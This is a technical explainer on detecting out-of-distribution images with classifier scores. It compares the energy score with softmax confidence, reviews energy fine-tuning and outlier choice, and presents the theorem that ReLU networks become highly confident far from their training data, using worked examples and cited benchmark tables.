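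Which score works best depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares softmax confidence, energy, and the largest logit. Softmax confidence did best for a ResNet-50d, energy for a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit for a Swin Transformer.

Liu and colleagues illustrate their score with two real images and a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19. A house number from SVHN had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. The energies are much further apart, but detection depends only on how a score ranks images, and softmax confidence also ranks the CIFAR-10 image as more familiar. The pair therefore doesn't show that energy is better at detecting unfamiliar images, which would require results on whole datasets.

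### Results without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 against six sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives FPR95 in percent. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 contain images of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5 | 40.1 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
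| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5 | 35.6 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8 | 8.3 | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 52.2 | 27.6 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0 | 33.0 | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The main result is that average FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%. AUROC hardly changed on average, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. The drop on Textures is too large to come only from thresholds that accept more than 95% of familiar images, so energy must do worse than softmax confidence at some stricter thresholds. A system that can refer many cases to a person might therefore do better with softmax confidence on images like those in Textures.

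The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. About three quarters of that improvement came from the cropped LSUN images, and the rate rose slightly on SVHN.

Energy can also lose its advantage when the unfamiliar images are close to the familiar ones. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024), which tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, energy lowered average FPR95 from 51.5% to 38.4% on three sets of clearly different images but raised it from 56.9% to 60.6% on NINCO, a set chosen to be closer to ImageNet.

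A higher temperature made the energy score worse in Liu and colleagues' tests, although it had helped ODIN. When T is very large, −E is approximately T log K plus the average of all K logits. The first term is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the average logit. At a large T, ODIN instead ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the others.

### Does energy follow the density of the inputs?

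Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs of that kind are in the training distribution. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised probability of the input and class together, so that p(x, k) = exp(logit k) / Z. Here Z is the total over all possible inputs and classes.
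2. Add up the classes to get p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.
3. Take logarithms, which gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by −E gives the same order as ranking them by p(x). By the earlier formula, the log of softmax confidence is E plus the largest logit, and Liu and colleagues argue that adding this logit destroys the alignment with p(x). Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms tend to offset each other.

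The algebra is correct, but p(x) here is only the density that the logits define. Even an untrained network defines one if Z is finite, which it may not be when energy can keep falling far from the data. The cross-entropy loss doesn't require this density to resemble that of the training data.

Suppose a network adds 5 to all ten logits for the house number. Its class probabilities don't change, and neither would its loss under any label, but its energy falls from −7.11 to −12.11. Judged by energy, the house number now looks more familiar than the CIFAR-10 image. The network could add a different constant for each input, and so produce any ranking by energy, without changing the loss. Burapacheep and Li prove in an appendix that energy need not reflect the density for this reason.

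A second reason to doubt the claim is that doubling the number of photographs of one kind in a training set, while keeping the same mixture of labels, would raise their density without changing their ideal class probabilities.

### What may fix the level in practice

A real network's constants aren't arbitrary, so the claim is more plausible as a description of what training tends to do. Burapacheep and Li argue, for a closely related score, that training raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers the others. The largest logit dominates the energy, so the energy of training examples should fall.

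The photograph with logits 2, 1 and −1 shows when this works. If training could adjust the logits directly, a small step of size s with the label "cat" would change them by about 0.295s, −0.259s and −0.035s. The average of these changes, weighted by the class probabilities, gives the change in −E. It is about 0.14s, so the energy falls. With the label "dog", −E changes by about −0.31s and the energy rises. If 70% of the labels are "cat" and 30% are "dog", the two effects nearly cancel. Familiar inputs therefore get lower energy mainly when their labels are predictable. This argument doesn't establish what happens to the energy of unfamiliar inputs, which depends on the same weights.

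Weight decay may settle the overall level of the logits. In the cat example the three changes add up to zero, apart from rounding, and this holds for every example because the probabilities and the label shares each sum to 1. Most classifiers compute their logits with a final linear layer, which multiplies the network's internal features by one set of weights per class. Because the changes to the logits cancel, ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss never changes the sum of these sets. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, gradually brings the sum towards zero. Every input, familiar or not, then has nearly the same average logit. Optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, which breaks the exact cancellation, so the level may be less settled in networks trained with them.

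If the average logit is zero, (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) can't both occur. Subtracting the average turns both into (3.33, −1.67, −1.67), so their energies become equal. With a zero average, the largest logit is also proportional to its gap above the average of the others, the quantity ODIN uses at a large temperature. This may be why energy and ODIN performed so similarly in Liu and colleagues' tests, with average FPR95 of 33.0% and 35.7% respectively on CIFAR-10, and 73.6% and 74.6% on CIFAR-100.

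Even with the average settled, energy is not a density, and differences between classes remain. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits on familiar data, even when the evidence for a particular input is no stronger. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

Burapacheep and Li obtain a density by restricting the network. They scale each image's features to a vector of length 1 and compute each class's logit from how closely the vector points in that class's direction. They assume each class's vectors follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on a sphere. If all classes are equally common and equally spread out, the logarithm of the summed exponentials equals the log density plus a constant. This is a density of the features, not of the images, and it is only as accurate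 as the assumed distribution.

Density may not be the right quantity for detecting unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues compared their energy score with JEM, a classifier also trained to model the density of the images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, JEM's density score had an AUROC of 0.67 against both SVHN and CIFAR-100. The energy of an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 against SVHN and 0.87 against CIFAR-100. The networks differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that energy's success as a detector is weak evidence that it measures density.

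### Fine-tuning with two margins

Liu and colleagues also trained networks to have the energies they wanted. They took a trained classifier and continued for ten more passes over the training data, now also showing it unlabelled outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web. They removed any that also appear in CIFAR. The new loss is the cross-entropy on familiar images plus 0.1 times an energy term:

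average over familiar images of max(0, E − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E)²

The first part penalises familiar images with energies above the margin m_in. The second penalises outliers with energies below the margin m_out. According to the paper's appendix, the best margins for CIFAR-10 were −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. The main text lists −3, −5 and −7 as the candidates for m_in, so it seems to have swapped the candidates for the two margins.

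With these margins, the CIFAR-10 image with an energy of −11.19 has a penalty of 11.81², or about 139. If the house number were one of the outliers, its energy of −7.11 would have a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. Fine-tuning would lower the CIFAR-10 image's energy a lot and raise the house number's a little.

Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin for the difference between familiar and outlier energies. The difference could stabilize, but the energies themselves did not, as one would expect if the cross-entropy loss does not fix their overall level.

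The main comparison was with outlier exposure, an earlier method that uses the same kind of data but trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on outliers. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 3.32% with energy fine-tuning and 8.53% with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

### What a fine-tuned energy measures

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the fine-tuned energy would be if training minimised the loss perfectly. Suppose that an input x has probability p of being a familiar image and 1 − p of being an outlier. For energies between the two margins, the expected penalty is

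p (E − m_in)² + (1 − p)(m_out − E)²

The minimum is at E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out, a weighted average of the margins. With margins of −23 and −5, this gives −E = 5 + 18p. One network can both classify and reach this energy, because adding a constant to all of an input's logits can produce any energy without changing the class probabilities, though this same freedom undermines the density claim.

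Since −E rises with p, the ideal fine-tuned energy ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal binary classifier that only distinguishes the training data from the chosen outliers. The score therefore measures how much more typical an input is of the training data than of those outliers, and it changes with the choice of outliers.

If the outliers were uniform random noise, the ranking would match the density of the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 images from such noise. It detected the noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged only 0.46 across seven other test sets. Telling photographs from noise is so easy that a network learns little about other photographs by doing it.

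The choice of outliers also mattered in more realistic tests. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because of offensive content, so Bitterwolf and colleagues compared it with OpenImages, another large collection. The table shows FPR95, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The averages cover seven test sets, most of them shared between the two comparisons.

| Method | OpenImages, average | OpenImages, on CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images, average | Tiny Images, on CIFAR-100 |
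|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 53.0 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 62.9 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6 | 65.6 | 9.0 | 30.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Two-way classifier | 19.6 | 77.5 | 7.6 | 24.7 |

With OpenImages as the outliers, energy fine-tuning was worse than plain softmax confidence at detecting CIFAR-100 images, although its average was much better. With Tiny Images as the outliers, it halved the error rate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from Tiny Images, so those outliers were unusually similar to the test images. The two comparisons also used networks from different training runs, so the choice of outliers may not explain the whole difference.

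The two-way classifier in the table shares most of its network with an ordinary classifier, and its averages are close to energy fine-tuning's, as the theorem predicts. Energy fine-tuning does not outperform outlier exposure here, even though the Tiny Images comparison used the networks that Liu and colleagues published. The large advantage of those networks on CIFAR-10 therefore depended partly on the choice of test sets.

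### Differences that never reach the logits

Two inputs with the same logits get the same energy score, even if their internal features differ. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) shows that such differences are easy to find in a typical classifier. The last layer combines the features into logits, and there are usually more features than classes, so some changes to the features leave the logits unchanged.

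In a network with three features and two classes, where the two logits equal the first two features, features of (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 50) both produce logits of 4 and 1. The energy is −4.05 in both cases, even if 50 is an unusual value for the third feature. The CIFAR-10 networks in the study had 128 features and ten classes, so at least 118 independent directions of change in the features had no effect on the logits. Softmax confidence and ODIN's temperature scaling have the same limitation because they also depend only on the logits. Other changes to the features affect the logits only slightly.

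Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried two remedies, an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the last layer and a loss penalty that applies when some direction of change has too little effect. They applied both to VOS, which trains the energy score with artificial outliers. On CIFAR-10, reducing the features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered average FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2%, although results varied by several points between training runs.

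The remedies sometimes made results worse. Reducing the features to ten raised FPR95 to 37.6% and lowered classification accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a different method of making artificial outliers, the penalty alone raised FPR95 from 39.3% to about 65%. Combining the penalty with a reduction to 100 features lowered FPR95 to 36.5%.

The extra layer doesn't remove the blind spot. Ten logits can still depend on at most ten independent directions among the original 128 features, so the extra layer only changes where the network discards the rest. The gains probably come from changes in what the network learns, including how VOS creates its outliers in feature space.

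### A test on diseased leaves

Most of these results come from small benchmark images. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) instead trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The unfamiliar images were cars, textures and flowers. Shah fine-tuned the model with 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The table shows AUROC.

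| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, no retraining | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "unfamiliar" class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without retraining, energy and softmax confidence were about equally poor, and both rated flowers as more familiar than apple leaves more than half the time. These figures don't support Shah's description of energy without retraining as a meaningful improvement. Fine-tuning reduced FPR95 on flowers from almost 100% to 21%, while balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the five classes, fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%.

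The network with separate outputs used no outliers. It makes an independent yes-or-no prediction for each class, so adding a constant to all its logits does change its loss. Shah attributes the improvement to the classes no longer competing for probability. The improvement also fits the argument that ordinary cross-entropy doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, although the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

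Shah trained the extra "unfamiliar" class on the same 1,600 outliers used for energy fine-tuning. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the two methods should rank inputs identically in the ideal case, so the gap between them on flowers must come from the practical details of training. One difference is that the extra-class network started from ImageNet weights, whereas energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier.

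Shah also measured the distance from each image's features to those of its five nearest training images. Even without retraining, this distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81. The features therefore contained much of the information needed to reject the flowers, but neither softmax confidence nor energy recovered it from the logits.

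## Why can a ReLU network be certain far from its training data, and does it happen in practice?

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the larger of zero and its input. Most of the image classifiers described so far are ReLU networks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up almost any input far enough makes such a network almost certain of some class.

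The theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but photographs can't be scaled that way because pixel values have a fixed range. Later studies found that confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images, which is consistent with the theorem.

### A network with one hidden unit

A simple example network takes a single number x as input and has one hidden unit, h = max(0, x), and two classes with logits 2h + 1 and h. When x is positive, the logits are 2x + 1 and x, so the first class leads by x + 1 and the softmax confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−(x + 1))). When x is negative, the hidden unit outputs zero and the logits stay at 1 and 0.

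| x | Logits | Softmax confidence | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1, 0 | 0.731 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0.881 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 11, 5 | 0.9975 | 11.00 |
| 10 | 21, 10 | 0.99998 | 21.00 |

Suppose all the training inputs lay between −1 and 1. Beyond 1, the logits continue along the same straight lines, so confidence keeps rising as x increases, even though nothing in the data justifies near-certainty at x = 10. On the negative side, confidence stays at 0.731 however far x moves away.

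### The theorem and its proof

In a larger network, each hidden unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies the input by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the input. The on-off patterns divide the input space into regions with flat boundaries. With N hidden units there are at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. It is also finite in networks with convolutions, skip connections, and average or max pooling.

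The proof follows an input x as a growing number α multiplies it:

1. The point αx moves along a ray from the origin.
2. Each region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ray therefore can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k is the slope of the logit along the ray and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest slope leads class j by α(s_max − s_j) plus a constant, so its lead grows in proportion to the distance.
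4. The softmax confidence is 1/(1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights on the input in the final region. The one-unit network breaks this condition on the negative side, where both logits are constant. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it, unless the network's output is constant. If a network breaks the condition in one region, the theorem's conclusion still holds in the regions that meet it.

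The theorem covers "almost any" input rather than every input because two classes with different weights can still have the same slope along a particular ray. If they tie for the largest slope, the gap between their scores does not keep growing. Such rays take up no volume in the input space, so a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one.

A small amount of scaling can be enough to make a network almost certain. Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each image to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid because some pixel values exceeded the maximum.

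### Temperature and energy along a ray

Dividing the logits by a temperature T divides every gap between them by T. In the one-unit network with T = 1,000, the confidence reaches 0.99998 at x = 10,999 instead of x = 10. A fixed temperature only moves the problem farther from the training data, and an input far enough away still passes any threshold below 1. ODIN's perturbation doesn't help either, because it moves the input in the direction that raises confidence.

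Energy behaves differently because it depends on the level of the logits. At T = 1, −E exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes, so the two rise or fall together far along a ray. In the one-unit network, −E rises by about 2 each time x increases by 1, so the input looks more and more familiar by its energy score.

If all the slopes are negative, energy flags the input but softmax confidence doesn't. For example, with logits −x and −2x, softmax confidence at x = 10 is 0.99995, but −E is about −10, far below its value of 0.69 at x = 0. If the largest slope is zero, −E levels off.

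Ordinary training may make the favourable case rare. Weight decay tends to give every input nearly the same average logit, as explained in the discussion of energy. The slopes then average to about zero, so the largest must be positive unless they are all equal. For example, subtracting the average from logits of −x and −2x leaves 0.5x and −0.5x, so −E rises with x instead of falling. Energy should therefore usually fail along a ray, although this is less clear for networks whose training leaves the average logit free to vary.

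Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested networks trained with Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning, using uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 as the unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 was 100% for four of the five training sets and 38% for the fifth, Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The outliers used in the fine-tuning are ordinary images, so raising their energy doesn't control the network's slopes far from the training data.

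### Radial basis function networks

Certainty far from the data isn't inevitable for every classifier. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

logit k = sum over training examples l of w_kl · exp(−γ · (distance from x to example l)²)

The number γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are too, and each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

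For example, with a single centre at zero, γ = 1, and two classes with weights 5 and −5, the softmax confidence is 0.99995 at the centre, 0.975 at a distance of 1, 0.546 at 2 and 0.5003 at 3. The energy score also works here, because −E falls from 5.00 at the centre to 0.69 far away.

Hein and colleagues proved how far is far enough. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

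r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, which is 10 in the example. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of about 2.5. The paper calls it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence through training. Half of each training batch was noise images, and the loss on these was the logarithm of the softmax confidence, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurred it and stretched its contrast.

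A second version of the training used harder examples. For each noise image, it searched among images that differed by at most 0.3 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the one the network classified most confidently. It then lowered the network's confidence on that image instead of on the noise image itself. The table shows average softmax confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The altered noise in the third row comes from a longer search of the same kind.

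| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100, so both methods worked perfectly on the kind of noise they trained on. Only the worst-case version kept confidence low on noise deliberately searched for to raise it. Neither method reduced accuracy noticeably. Confidence also fell a lot on house numbers, but it hardly changed on CIFAR-100 or classrooms. Training on noise therefore didn't lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs whose structure was closer to that of the training images.

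The networks were still ReLU networks, so the theorem still applied. Worst-case training raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15 on MNIST, from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### An extra class with a faster-growing logit

Adding an "unfamiliar" class trained on outliers doesn't solve the problem by itself. If its logit is also linear in each region, the theorem guarantees that the network will be confident in some class far from the training data, but that class may be one of the original ones.

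Rashid and colleagues therefore made the extra logit a weighted sum of the squares of the network's last-layer features, with positive weights. As the features grow, this quadratic logit eventually overtakes the original classes' linear logits. They proved that the probability of any original class can't tend to 1, and that in a ReLU network the extra class has the highest probability far enough along almost every ray.

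The table shows FPR95 (%) for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The far-away inputs are noise either multiplied by 10,000 or moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The last column is an average over six unfamiliar test sets with ordinary pixel values.

| Method | Scaled noise | Random direction | Ordinary range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100.0 | 99.7 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.7 |
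| Density of the features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20.0 | 40.0 | 5.7 |
| Extra class, squared features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

Each figure for far-away inputs averages five training runs. For the linear extra class, the error bars match what we would see if the detector accepted every far-away input in one or two runs and none in the others. This fits the theory, since the outcome depends on which class has the largest slope after training. Squaring the features removed this dependence on chance. It made no real difference for inputs in the ordinary range, where both extra-class methods benefited from training on 300,000 outlier images.

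The guarantee applies only in the limit, so the extra class may not take over until the input is very far from the training data. Suppose the one-unit network had an extra logit of 0.01h². At x = 10, this logit would be only 1, against 21 for the first class, and the network would remain almost certain. The extra class would win only beyond x = 200.

Rashid and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each input to a standard size, so the logits stay bounded however large the input is. Transformers, which underlie most language models, normally include it. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, keeps the logits bounded only for inputs like the training data. Even bounded logits can produce unwarranted certainty, since the largest logit needs a lead of only 11 for a confidence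 of 0.99998.

### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies whether comparing several networks reveals what a single network misses. It covers four scores: softmax confidence, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is high when networks are individually certain but disagree. The results also apply to dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off units of one network.

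They were motivated by medical data and let a single feature grow instead of scaling the whole input. This is realistic for tables of measurements, where a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be 1,000 times too large. Unlike a pixel, such a value isn't limited to a fixed range.

Ulmer and Cinà proved that all four scores settle at fixed values as the feature grows, if every logit in the final region has a nonzero slope for every feature. For a single network, softmax confidence settles at 1 if the classes also have different slopes for the growing feature. They illustrated this with two interlocking half-moons of points in a plane, where large areas of constant uncertainty extended outwards from the data.

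However, a fixed score can still indicate uncertainty. Suppose that, far from the data, three networks in an ensemble assign 100% probability to class A and two assign 100% to class B. The average prediction is 60% A and 40% B, and its entropy and the mutual information are both 0.67 nats. A threshold on either score could flag this input. If all five networks assign 100% to A, both scores are zero and the system answers.

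The theorem shows that moving further from the training data eventually stops raising an ensemble's uncertainty. Detection then depends on whether the networks happen to disagree, so the theorem doesn't prove that ensembles always fail. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse networks could succeed in principle. In their half-moon example, an ensemble trained to keep its members different had smaller areas of constant uncertainty. Their proof doesn't cover categorical features, and they left open whether it extends to GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use.

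### What a limited pixel range changes

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, but that doesn't rule out false certainty. Hein and colleagues capped the pixel values of their scaled noise images at this maximum. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so the result is a valid image that is mostly white with darker specks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave 99.9% of such images a confidence above 0.95. The share was at least 98.7% on the other three datasets.

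Such an image is unlikely to come from a camera, though. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that examples with one or two inputs give a misleading picture of larger networks. In two dimensions, the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to move a familiar one further from the origin. With images, this means raising the brightness or contrast, and they question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar.

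Softmax confidence has no obvious mechanism for detecting unfamiliar inputs, yet its published AUROCs for images, text and speech mostly ranged from about 0.75 to 0.99. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05. Pearce and colleagues propose two reasons why an ordinary network performs this well.

### Class layout and feature filtering

The first reason is how the last layer arranges the classes. Each class has a set of weights that points in a direction in the space of last-layer features. Pearce and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, loss is lowest when these directions are spread evenly, which for three classes means 120 degrees apart. Training examples cluster tightly along the directions, and unfamiliar inputs can fall in the large low-confidence area between the clusters. The trained networks they examined came fairly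 close to this arrangement, although related classes such as dog breeds tended to have somewhat similar directions.

To test whether the layout matters, they trained small networks on three digits, fixed the last-layer weights in various arrangements and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but AUROC was high only when the weight directions were evenly spread or the network was free to learn them. This is good evidence that the layout affects AUROC, though only for one small task.

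The second reason is that a deep network filters its input. Its later features respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns or combines them unusually. Pearce and colleagues summarise both effects in a simplified formula:

softmax confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m · (1/(K − 1) + c)))

The overall size of the feature vector is m, and c, the cosine of its angle to the nearest class direction, measures how familiar the combination of features is. With ten classes, m = 10 and c = 1, the confidence is 0.9999. Halving only m lowers it to 0.966, and halving only c lowers it to 0.980. Halving both lowers it to 0.70, so Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the input.

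In another test, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence in each class were noisy but contained recognisable features of the digits. This supports the idea of filtering, but the test covered only a tiny fraction of the 2^81 possible patterns, and random sampling is unlikely to find the kind of confident noise that Hein and colleagues easily found with a directed search.

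Depth seems to strengthen the filtering. When Pearce and colleagues added layers to networks trained on digits or clothing, accuracy soon levelled off, but the networks kept getting better at detecting images from the other dataset. A network with one or two inputs has almost nothing to filter, which may be why simple diagrams show so much false certainty.

### Extrapolation or overlap?

An unfamiliar image can get a high confidence in two ways. Its features may lie beyond those of the training examples, on the side where the network is confident, as in the theorem, or they may match those of a training example. No score computed from the features can detect the second case. For example, in one network trained to recognise ankle boots, the features of handwritten digits consistently matched those of boots.

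Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each problem contributes. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They then compared the entropy of the softmax probabilities with a score based on the density of the training features, which also rejects features that lie too far out. They took the gain in AUROC from using density as the contribution of extrapolation, and the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC as the contribution of overlap.

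| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

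(The paper prints the overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7%, but its own average requires 10.7%.) Overlap accounted for more of the loss on average, but extrapolation accounted for more on the two simplest datasets. The split depends on the density estimate, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Where the mixture fits the features badly, the method counts the resulting errors as overlap. The extrapolation column also includes losses from ambiguous training examples, for which low confidence is correct.

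Networks first trained on ImageNet did much better. After further training on one of five datasets (satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers or bean leaves), they separated it from the other four with an average AUROC of 0.995 using softmax entropy and 1.000 using density. The task was easy because these datasets look very different from one another. Such results shouldn't be expected everywhere, since Shah's leaf classifier usually had higher softmax confidence for flowers than for leaves.

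### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's outputs tend to move towards one fixed prediction as inputs become less familiar. They call it the optimal constant solution, the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With cross-entropy loss, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 0.1.

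They tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The unfamiliar data included blurred or noisy images, sketches, new subtypes of the training classes, and reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 meant it separated the two perfectly.

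The outputs generally moved closer to the constant as this score rose. The text result is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the constant.

In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that features of unfamiliar images became smaller in the later layers because they increasingly pointed in directions to which the next layer's weights hardly respond. The remaining signal came mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced almost exactly the optimal constant solution on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Features of unfamiliar images also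 shrank in networks with batch or layer normalisation.

In another of their experiments, networks predicted both a number and its variance. The predicted variance grew as the images became less familiar, moving towards the value that best fits the training data when the input is ignored. This conflicts with the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero, although shrinking could explain why class probabilities even out.

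### How certainty and drift can both occur

In the one-unit network, the feature h grows as x increases, and the confidence tends to 1. As x decreases, h falls to zero and only the biases remain, which give a confidence of 0.731. If 73.1% of the training labels belonged to the first class, 0.731 would be the optimal constant prediction.

The simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues shows the same contrast for larger networks. As an image's pixel values are scaled up along a ray, the size m eventually grows in proportion while the angle approaches a fixed value, so the confidence rises towards 1. An ordinary unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the usual range and patterns that match the network's features poorly, so m and c both tend to fall, which lowers the confidence.

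Kang and colleagues' theory is also consistent with the theorem. It concerns deep ReLU networks with inputs of length at most 1. Training tends to give these networks weights that respond strongly to very few directions, so features that lie mostly outside those directions nearly vanish. Multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the output, before any final bias is added, by exactly ten. The output can therefore be small for an unfamiliar input of ordinary size and still become large as that input is scaled up. The theory doesn't prove that the features of unfamiliar inputs will lie mostly outside the important directions, although the measurements suggest that they often do.

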